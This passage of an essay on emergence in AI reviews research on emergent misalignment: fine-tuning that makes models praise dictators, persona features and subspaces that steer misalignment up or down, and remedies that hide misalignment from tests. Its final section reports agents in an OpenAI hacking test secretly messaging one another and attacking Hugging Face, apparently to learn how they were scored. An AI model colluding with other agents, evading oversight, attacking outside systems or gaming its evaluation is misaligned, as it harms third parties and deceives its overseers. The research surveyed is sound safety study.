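The average follows a power law, in which making a hundred times as many attempts always divides the unsolved share by about ten. No individual problem in the set follows this pattern. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with a success rate well above 1/k, so most of the unsolved problems have rates below about 1/k. Problems with rates that low make up √(1/k) of the set, so the unsolved share falls roughly as the square root of 1/k.

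*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to explain a puzzling result from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024). The earlier paper let models attempt problems many times and found that minus the logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts. This quantity nearly equals the share of problems left unsolved when that share is small. The 2025 paper re-examined the results of Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the simple calculation predicts, while the average over problems followed the power law.

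They also proved when this happens. If the density of success rates near zero is approximately C × p^(b−1), the unsolved share approaches C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. With C and b both equal to 0.5, this gives the 0.89/√k above. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies a density of this form near zero.

This is a short deduction of a novel pattern from the parts, the combination that Butterfield says ought to surprise people. The lower-level description is also better for prediction. In simulated data with a known exponent, estimating the exponent by fitting the distribution of single-attempt success rates gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the averages.

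The exponent depends on both the model and the set of problems. Removing the 10% of problems with success rates below 0.01 also removes the power law. After 1,000 attempts, the unsolved share of the remaining problems is less than one in a million, compared with 28 in a thousand for the full set. A test designer who drops very hard problems on the grounds that no model solves them could therefore change the form of the curve even if the model stays the same.

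### Smooth curves from separate skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) propose a related explanation of why the loss of language models falls so smoothly with size. They suppose that a network learns many separate skills, called quanta, that it either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

Suppose the share of predictions that depend on the k-th most useful skill is proportional to k^(−1.5). A network with the first 10 skills then lacks the skill it needs in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 7.6 per cent for 100 skills and 2.4 per cent for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in skills divides this percentage by about √10. If larger networks have room for proportionally more skills, the average loss follows a power law in network size, even though each skill appears all at once.

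Both explanations produce the same kind of curve, but in the repeated attempts each part improves smoothly and exponentially, whereas in Michaud's model each part is a step. Smooth average scores are therefore an example of multiple realisation, since different underlying patterns can produce them.

The evidence for the two explanations differs in strength. Researchers can measure the success rate on each mathematics problem directly. Michaud and colleagues confirmed their explanation in small networks trained on many separate puzzles, but they had chosen the puzzles' frequencies to match what the explanation requires. In language models, they found that loss falls abruptly with model size on some tokens and gradually on others, but nobody has an independent list of the skills to count.

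In Michaud's model, a general factor could arise even if no two skills shared any mechanism. If all networks learn the same skills in the same order, the number of skills a network has learned determines its score on every test. Scores on different tests would then rise and fall together across networks, and one number would predict them well. A factor describes how the networks in a sample differ from one another, and it need not correspond to a component inside any of them that is used in every task.

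### When the score says something about a new task

An index can be useful without such a component, provided that whatever made the old scores move together also applies to the new task and the new model. Researchers can test this by leaving some tasks out and predicting the scores on them, as Kearns did. Ruan and colleagues estimated capabilities from seven standard benchmarks and used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. According to Kearns's review, their predictions were more accurate than predictions from training compute or model size.

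METR relied on similar reasoning when its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones in software and research. That inference is reasonable for a model built much like its predecessors, but it would be weaker for one trained in a new way, because the trend contains no information about such models.

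Without a test on new tasks, a score is only a summary of existing results. It may still be convenient, since it is easier to read than the full table of results it is calculated from. But we can't recover the table from the score, and the results it leaves out may be the ones we need.

"Raise the index by ten points" is also not a well-defined intervention. A developer could do it by improving the training data in general or by training on questions that resemble the tests, and these would have very different effects on everything else the model does. Putting the leaky four-state chain in group A is ambiguous in the same way.

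Newsroom America's summary attributes much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that a program can check. This method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. Older models that did well in mathematics may also have had better judgement, because more and better general training improved both. If developers now improve mathematical ability separately, that correlation will weaken, and a higher index will be weaker evidence of good judgement than it used to be. A sample of judgement tasks, marked by people, would then be more useful than another dozen mathematics benchmarks.

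## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Safety researchers often summarise a model's many different answers in one number, the share that are misaligned. Roughly, a misaligned answer shows an intent to harm or control people, or encourages illegal or unethical acts. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one subject can raise this share on many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects other than code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

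Fine-tuning a model on nearly identical vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course, produced little of the broad misalignment. The apparent purpose of whoever wrote the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means unexpectedly broad: behaviour changes on subjects beyond the one used in training. Other senses of the word compare small models with large ones, or a whole with its parts. The name therefore leaves open whether the bad answers have one internal cause or only a shared label.

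### A feature that raises and lowers misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI using wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

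Their explanation is that models learn to imitate the many kinds of author and character in their training text. A model fine-tuned on bad advice can fit it by giving more weight to the characters likely to offer it. Those characters also behave badly on other subjects, so the model does too.

To look for such a character inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock. Each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activations. The search had three steps:

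1. They ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the model with each one, which means adding a multiple α of the feature's direction v to the activations h, so that h becomes h + αv.
3. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving no more than 10 per cent of replies incoherent.

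The most effective feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activation also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

The feature's activation sometimes provided an earlier warning of misalignment than the model's answers. The researchers varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in sampled answers once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the feature's activation rose substantially at 5 per cent. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

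This is good evidence that the feature contains information the test score lacks. But the researchers admit that their case was easy, since they already knew which behaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it.

Reversing the effect took little training. About 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A normal score on general questions therefore doesn't show that retraining has undone the original fine-tuning.

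### Removing a subspace during training

Wang and colleagues found their feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so it could have been a by-product of becoming misaligned. In July 2026 Nadaf, an independent researcher, avoided this problem by looking for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, read the same reply twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

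For each of four subjects, including code, these differences gave a four-dimensional subspace out of 5,120 dimensions. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Nadaf combined the four subjects' subspaces and tested the result by adding it and removing it.

Removing a direction means subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it. For a single direction u of length 1,

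h becomes h − (h · u)u.

If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the removal leaves (0, 4), and later layers can no longer use the first number. Nadaf applied this removal at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate experiment, he applied it to the weight gradient, the list of changes that training would make to the weights. This stopped the weights from changing in ways that write directly into the subspace.

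| Intervention | Misaligned replies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Add it to the untouched model | up to 45.4% | none with a random vector of the same size |

The 27.7 per cent comes from 2,100 replies to 83 questions, across three training seeds. Misalignment in the untouched model rose steadily with the amount added, which is further evidence that the subspace affects behaviour.

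Many parts of the network already write into the subspace, and training can make them do so more by changing their inputs, which may explain why the gradient removal failed. The two removal experiments trained different sets of weights, so each can be compared only with its own control.

The fall to zero is hard to interpret because the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was being trained on, with its score for that behaviour falling from 0.90 to 0. The removal may have deleted a misaligned character, or it may have left the model unable to portray any bad character. Nadaf says he can't tell which happened. His random subspace is a weak control for general damage because, although it had the same number of dimensions, it may have carried much less of the model's activity.

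Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. Either the model can produce the behaviour in other ways once it has formed, or removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

Nadaf also reports a result by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a smaller model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent, although they trained only one model per condition. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the constant push. "Reduce the persona" is therefore ambiguous, since deleting a direction and pushing against it can have opposite effects.

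His own fine-tunes on code didn't reproduce the contrast Betley found between insecure code and the educational version. Models gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. His evidence about the subspace comes from one model, and mostly from fine-tunes on bad advice, so it doesn't explain why the educational framing protected GPT-4o.

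### Tracing features to web documents

If these features exist before fine-tuning, the model must have acquired them earlier. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text that might have produced them. They studied four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security advice. After fine-tuning, 17 to 35 per cent of replies were misaligned.

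The researchers chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested sarcasm, manipulation, safety or similar themes, and steered with each one. Only 25 produced misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made 62 per cent of 240 replies misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning. It activates on requests for the model to play an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. In the other three models, the selected features averaged 2 to 5 per cent at their best settings, while random features reached 0.2 per cent or less, so choosing features by their meaning does help.

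Next, the team measured how strongly each of 23 features responded to a million web documents. This is a form of data attribution, the attempt to connect something in a model to the text behind it. The documents that drew the strongest responses included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and opinionated blog posts. Sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on almost any topic.

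The link is only a correlation. The developers haven't published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public collection as a substitute and can't say whether a model ever saw a particular document. To test whether such documents can cause misalignment, they fine-tuned models on the top documents for three features. Lightly edited human text never produced a clear effect. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent 32 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4 per cent misalignment, with less than 10 per cent incoherence. Similar pairs based on random documents produced 4.0 per cent misalignment in the same model.

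The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text. The experiment doesn't separate those two.

These experiments also show that a persona feature can become more active without the assistant adopting that persona, which limits the feature's use as a warning of misalignment. Fine-tuning on the unedited documents made the matching feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models mostly began to write like web pages and did not become coherently misaligned.

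### Damage to all the model's characters

On Wang's account, harmful fine-tuning moves the assistant towards a darker character and can leave the model's other characters unchanged. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026), Costa and Vicente suggest that such fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms that keep characters distinct and consistent.

They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora, and to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times, which gave 30,000 answers per model. They compared the original versions of four models from OpenAI and Alibaba with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code.

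Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers of all four models more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after secure code and 73 per cent after insecure code. A measure of consistency across repeated answers fell by an average of 75 per cent after insecure code and 60 per cent after secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind causes much of the instability. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge.

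To look inside one of the models, Costa and Vicente recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and counted how many directions the differences between characters effectively used. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the count is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The count is 4 when four directions have equal variance, and 16/10, or 1.6, when their variances are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Moving every character the same distance in a dark direction leaves the variances unchanged, so a fall in the count must have another cause.

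After fine-tuning on insecure code, the count in the last layer was 10.5 per cent lower than in the original model. This fall was about 7 percentage points larger than the fall after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point, and each condition had only one training run. This is modest evidence of a real change in how the model represents characters, but it is not evidence that the change causes harmful answers.

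The secure-code models are evidence that collapse doesn't fully explain the misalignment. They also lost most of their consistency, but their average alignment scores stayed between 82 and 96 out of 100, while the insecure-code models scored 42 to 68.

Costa and Vicente accept that both changes can happen together, so the test must show whether either can happen alone. They propose fine-tuning on harmful data while also training the model to keep its original answers for a wide range of characters. If the assistant still becomes misaligned while the other characters stay distinct and consistent, collapse is not necessary for misalignment. If the assistant does not become misaligned, collapse probably contributes, provided that an equally strong constraint on something unrelated doesn't also prevent misalignment.

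An easier test would be to give the questionnaire to Nadaf's untouched model while adding the subspace, which made that model misaligned without changing any weights. Distinct, stable characters would show that a shift towards a bad persona is sufficient, but blurred ones would leave the question open, since a large added vector might itself disrupt them.

### What steering can prove

Steering experiments show that pushing a model's activations in some direction can produce a behaviour, but the fine-tuned model may produce that behaviour in another way. Vetter and colleagues found a case of this in two of their models, where the features that induced the most misalignment failed to reverse it consistently across the medical, legal and security fine-tunes. The 62 per cent rate was also well above any rate that fine-tuning produced, so steering may have pushed that model into states that training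 never reaches.

Success at steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Suppose, for example, that the later layers use only the sum of two activations, h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (5, −4) raises the sum by 1, so all three vectors have the same effect on the output, even though the first two are at right angles.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalise this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, the output after steering is approximately

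original output + αJv,

where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each activation. If some vector w has no effect, so that Jw = 0, then v + w steers exactly as well as v. In tests on two models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector made little difference. Two methods of finding a vector for sentiment gave directions that pointed partly in opposite ways (a cosine of −0.54), and the resulting texts had similar scores.

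That last result is weaker than it sounds, because two vectors would also give similar scores if neither changed the sentiment much. J also depends on the prompt. If the later layers use h₁ − h₂ on another prompt, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have opposite effects there. Testing on more varied prompts can rule out some candidates, though it may never leave exactly one.

Lowering a behaviour by steering has the same problem. Suppose fine-tuning raised h₁ by 1. Subtracting (0, 1) cancels the effect on the sum, even though fine-tuning never changed h₂. Removal is more informative here, because setting h₂ to zero leaves the rise in h₁ in place. Nadaf's removal experiments are therefore better evidence about the natural cause than his experiments that add the subspace, even though removal damaged the narrow task. But removal after training had only a partial effect, so his subspace is unlikely to be the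 whole cause.

### One label for several traits

If a single property explained emergent misalignment, different harmful datasets should produce much the same change inside a model, and some do. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model's activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

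They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned replies fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for medical advice, from 50.7 to 12.5 for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 for sports. Replacing these heads had more effect than replacing any of ten random sets. However, the final test used only nine prompts with 16 replies to each, and more than half of the medical copy's misalignment remained.

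All three datasets consist of advice, and the similarity does not hold outside that group. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned replies in differently trained versions of Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice significantly increased its misalignment.

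Models can also give similarly harmful answers while describing themselves in opposite ways. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets. They then gave each version a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of 150 trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned one every time.

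Yet when the researchers asked 350 questions ten times each, the legal model gave at least one harmful answer to 92 per cent of them, as often as the models that described themselves as misaligned. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were nearly perpendicular. A safety check that relied on asking the model about itself would have worked for three of the datasets and failed for the others.

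Wang's ten features suggest a similar division. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate on facts, while a sarcasm feature did reduce its factual accuracy. Each harmful dataset also produced its own mixture of bad behaviours, which no single feature reproduced.

Even when a model's score on a single persona measure is known, its training data still helps predict its behaviour. The instruction "set the model's persona to misaligned" is also ambiguous, because adding menace, sarcasm or a taste for domination would have different results.

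### A better variable than a list of bad answers?

The advantage of a list of bad answers is that the model really wrote each one, but the list gives little guidance about new questions unless its entries have something in common. The persona description supplies that common element and has led to successful predictions. It gave reason to expect that training on car advice might affect answers about money, and the toxic persona feature showed a change in the cheating model that the standard questions missed.

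It is much worse at predicting which questions will draw misaligned replies. Before any removal, Nadaf's misaligned model never gave misaligned replies to some questions but gave them almost half the time to others. Li and colleagues predicted part of this variation before fine-tuning. For each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

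These correlations come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer where the relation was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. For the advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful reply. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a complete switch of character. When Li and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, its answers showed no such trend with distance.

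The form of the training examples mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as programming tasks, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Rewriting advice as code sharply reduced misalignment. We would not expect so large a difference if misalignment depended only on the bad character implied by the content.

"Misaligned persona" is therefore a better variable than a bare list, but it works best as a name for a family of traits, each measured on specified kinds of prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, tested common remedies such as diluting the harmful data or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the findings show that these remedies can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original training. A developer who tries to repair a model trained on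 insecure code should therefore test it again on programming requests, even if it no longer praises dictators when asked general questions.

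## Attention heads and groups of agents measured as wholes

A label such as "misaligned persona" is useful only as far as it predicts answers and responds to intervention, and researchers have had to check this case by case. Some theorists want a general formula for testing whether any system with parts is "more than the sum of its parts". They and others have applied such formulas to attention heads within one model and to groups of AI agents.

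### Effective information

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that a grouped description of a system can contain stronger causal relationships than a more detailed one. Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) defends the idea with the example of a thermostat. Someone who knew the state of every particle in a room could predict the thermostat's reading. But no exact arrangement of particles is necessary for a reading of 20°C, because many other arrangements would produce it too. A room temperature of 20°C is necessary, so Hoel considers it the better answer to what caused the reading.

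The 2013 theory used a measure called effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often, lets it take one step, and works out how much the result depends on the setting:

effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state set)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit of entropy and four have 2 bits.

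In the earlier four-state chain, states 1 to 3 move at random among themselves and state 4 stays put. If the experimenter sets each state with probability 1/4, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. Setting state 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely results, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and setting state 4 leaves none. The average uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. In the grouped description, A (states 1 to 3) always leads to A, and B (state 4) always leads to B, so setting each group half the time gives exactly 1 bit. The grouped description seems to gain 0.19 bits, which the theory calls causal emergence.

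The main objection is that the two calculations describe different experiments. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in group A three-quarters of the time, while setting the two groups equally often puts it there half the time. The gain disappears if both descriptions use the same experiment:

| How often the experimenter sets states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Detailed description | Grouped description |
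|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This is true in general. A theorem of information theory implies that grouping states can't increase the information if the experiment stays the same. The grouping helps the experimenter, since it shows that states 1 to 3 have the same effects and that setting all of them equally often wastes trials. That is a reason to use the grouped description, but it doesn't give the groups any causal power that the states lack.

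Hoel acknowledges that the uniform settings have drawn criticism, and his new version uses other quantities. For a description with n states,

determinism = 1 − average H(next state, given the state set) / log₂n

specificity = H(next state) / log₂n

score = determinism + specificity − 1.

With uniform settings, the detailed description of the chain scores 0.41 and the grouped one scores 1. With the settings in the second row of the table, the detailed score rises only to 0.50. A gap remains because the formula divides by log₂n, the most information that n states could carry. Both descriptions carry 1 bit, but the detailed one has four states, which could carry 2 bits, while the grouped one has two, which could carry only 1. The new score therefore measures how much of a description's detail makes a difference to what happens next. This is close to the idea of screening off, but it is weaker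 than the claim that the whole causes something its parts don't.

The new version also assigns causal contributions to several levels, whereas the old one picked only the best level. If we first merge states 1 and 2 and then add state 3, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.58 to 1, so the first merger contributes 0.17 and the second 0.42. Hoel calls a system more complex if its causal contributions are spread over more levels. He still sets all the states of each description equally often, so the original objection applies to the size of these contributions too.

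Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, accept that the answer depends on such choices and build them into the definition. They use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. A coarse-graining shows emergence, in their sense, if it meets three conditions:

- it belongs to a class of groupings that the researchers have agreed to allow;
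- it does more than rename things;
- it improves some attribute that the researchers have chosen.

By this definition, the chain shows emergence if the attribute is effective information with uniform settings, because that rises from 0.81 to 1 bit. It shows none if the attribute is the highest effective information that any settings can give, because that is 1 bit for both descriptions. Liu and Zhang say that emergence depends on the observer and note that existing measures can rank the same system differently.

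Liu and Zhang's own examples show that grouping alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. Reducing a network of 450 nodes to 9 communities raises all three of their measures of how closely connected the network is in one example, and lowers all three in the other. Their framework requires people to specify what they are claiming, which many claims of emergence don't do, but it leaves the choice of attribute to each field. Since a grouped description nearly always improves on something, if only length, just saying that a system "shows emergence" means little under this definition.

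### Information that only several parts provide

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two parts of a system provide about an outcome into three kinds. Unique information is available from only one part, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information is available only from both together. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

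The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If both bits are set by fair coin tosses, someone who sees only one of them has an even chance of guessing the outcome, but someone who sees both knows it for certain. The table compares this case with two others, in bits of information about the outcome.

| Outcome | First bit alone | Second bit alone | Both | Kind of information |
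|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two independent bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergistic |
| The first bit, whatever the second is | 1 | 0 | 1 | unique |
| The shared value of two identical bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundant |

Synergy doesn't make an outcome irreducible. Exclusive-or is addition modulo 2, and the same reasoning applies to addition modulo 113. If both numbers are random, neither alone provides any information about the answer, while together they provide log₂113, or 6.8 bits, all of it synergistic. Yet Nanda and colleagues used a one-line formula to explain how a network computes that answer. Synergy therefore measures only novelty in Butterfield's sense, relative to the single parts.

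The amount of synergy also depends on the inputs. If the first bit is 0 nine times out of ten, the outcome usually equals the second bit, so the second bit alone provides 0.53 bits and the synergy falls to 0.47, even though the exclusive-or rule is the same. Riedl and Rosas say that their criterion, unlike emergence with scale, doesn't depend on how anyone scores performance, but they acknowledge that it depends on the choice of parts, outcome, timescale and measure of redundancy.

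The measure of redundancy causes the most trouble. For two parts the definitions give three equations:

both = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

first alone = redundant + unique to the first

second alone = redundant + unique to the second

The equations have four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of them separately. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide individually. Suppose the outcome is the pair of bits. Each bit alone provides 1 bit of information about the pair, and both together provide 2. The rule makes 1 bit redundant, and the equations then make another bit synergistic. But the two bits are independent tosses, so it seems more natural to say that each provides 1 unique bit and that nothing is redundant or synergistic. Theorists have proposed many other definitions.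 Riedl and Rosas report that some of the requirements behind these definitions contradict one another and that no definition is best for every purpose.

Computation is another obstacle. The full decomposition has 4 terms for two parts, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas call it intractable from six parts upwards, and a language model can have hundreds of attention heads. Researchers therefore look at pairs or triplets, or use a cheaper test:

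(information that the whole provides about its own future) − (sum of the information that each part provides about that future)

A positive result means there is synergy, but a negative result does not rule it out. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that the sum counts shared information once for every part that has it. If ten parts all provide the same 0.1 bits, the test subtracts 1 bit instead of 0.1, which can hide real synergy. Sas and colleagues add the surplus back in stages, and each further stage takes more computing time. Their correction still requires a definition of redundancy.

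### Synergy between attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied the pairwise method to open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They gave each model six kinds of prompt, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had it generate 100 tokens in reply. At every token they recorded the size of each attention head's output. (In the DeepSeek model they used experts instead of heads. Experts are blocks that the model switches on for only some tokens.) For every pair of heads, they estimated how much synergistic and redundant information the two outputs provided about their own next values. They ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

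In all the models, the middle layers had the most synergistic heads, while the early and late layers had the most redundant ones. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually, so it doesn't come from the transformer design alone. A study of the human brain had found a similar arrangement, with redundancy highest in the regions that handle sensation and movement.

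The team then switched off heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and gave the models a set of mathematics problems. Scores fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones. Finally, they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, letting only half of its heads change. Over five runs of each kind, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (by 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by 5.0). The choice of heads made no significant difference in supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions.

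These interventions are good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but weaker evidence that those heads matter because of synergy. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, which could be important for other reasons. They were compared with random heads from the whole model or with redundant heads, which are mostly in the early and late layers. A better control would compare more and less synergistic heads within the same layer.

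The size of a head's output is also a crude summary. A head can copy "Quint" in one sentence and "Paris" in another with outputs of equal size, and this method would record no difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture what a head contributes. The outcome they measure is the heads' own next activity rather than the answer to the problem, so the measurement alone doesn't meet the criterion that Riedl and Rosas propose, and only the interventions connect it to the task.

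### Ten agents and a hidden number

The same mathematics applies when the parts are whole models. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game in which each agent guesses a whole number and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, so all ten then lower their guesses together. The group does better if some agents make large changes and others small ones.

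Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, they had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The proportion of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between conditions.

Riedl used the simpler test, with the group's total error as the whole and each agent's deviation from an equal share as a part. Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups individually had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. But when he combined the p-values from all the groups, the result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Both can be true if most groups have a slight tendency in the same direction. The combined result is then evidence about groups in general, and doesn't show whether a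 particular group is more than the sum of its agents. Combining hundreds of tests also magnifies any small bias in the comparison with chance, although Riedl repeated the analysis with several corrections.

Riedl's test on pairs of agents shows why the definition of redundancy matters. The outcome in this test is the next moves of both agents. If two agents never interact and each repeats its own last move, which was high or low with equal probability, the pair has 1 bit of synergy under the definition in his main analysis, for the same reason as the two coin tosses written side by side. He guards against such false positives by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data, including data that keep each agent's own sequence of moves but break the alignment between agents. He also repeats the analysis with the smaller-of-the-two rule, which he calls conservative because it tends to overestimate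 redundancy. But the three equations imply the opposite, because more redundancy means more synergy when the other quantities are fixed.

The groups that received only the rules had strong synergy but little useful coordination, as their agents' moves provided almost no information about the group's next error. In the groups told to think about others, sets of three agents did provide such information, but no more than the best pair among them, so the apparent coordination in these groups came largely from redundancy. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the two combined did (p = 0.014). This is plausible, since a team needs both a common aim and different contributions, but the result comes from one game and relies on a statistical adjustment for the fact that synergy, redundancy and success develop together.

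The instruction to think about others is an intervention on the group. It changed how the agents behaved together but did not make GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Riedl reports that several other models succeeded more often with personas and the instruction, while a small Llama model mostly kept overshooting.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents interacted, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly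 for information about how the test was scored, because many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

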